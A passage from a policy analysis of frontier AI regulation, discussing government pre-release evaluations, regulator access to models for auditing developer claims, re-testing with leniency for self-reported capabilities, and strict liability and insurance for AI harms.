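The value of mandatory tests depends on the people who run and check them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the framework it reviewed would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on the evaluator's capacity. The institute suggests that a government-run service might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

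The regulator's access to the model also matters. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, auditors tried to detect developers that had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Seeing inside the model helped the auditors more than extra queries or computing power did. The simulations used small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about frontier models, but they suggest that a regulator should not rely on scores a developer sends in.

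Even good scheduled tests would leave gaps, because someone like Model M's engineer may notice a missed ability months before the next test. Mandatory re-testing and leniency therefore work well together, as long as the leniency rule also covers abilities that a required test reveals.

### Would strict liability work better?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Nobody has to decide whether a missed capability was an honest mistake or carelessness, and the developer has reason to take precautions regulators haven't thought of.

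The harms may be far larger than any developer could pay for. Suppose a missed capability adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing 1 trillion euros. The expected harm is 100 million euros, but a developer with 10 billion euros in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only 1 million. Requiring insurance would help if insurers could price the risk, but Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are starting to exclude harms from AI. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to be more useful for the everyday risks of deploying AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

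A regulator could apply the same idea to fines and charge a developer for every missed capability, whether or not it was at fault. Without leniency, that would be the worst rule for re-testing. In the earlier arithmetic, a developer that owes the whole fine after a self-report never gains by re-testing, and this rule would put even careful developers in that position. A full waiver for self-reports would return them to the 44% threshold, as under the draft. The regulator would no longer have to judge the first test, but it could not treat a careful developer better than one that skimped on testing. In Europe, the rule would also require a change in the law, since fines there depend on fault.
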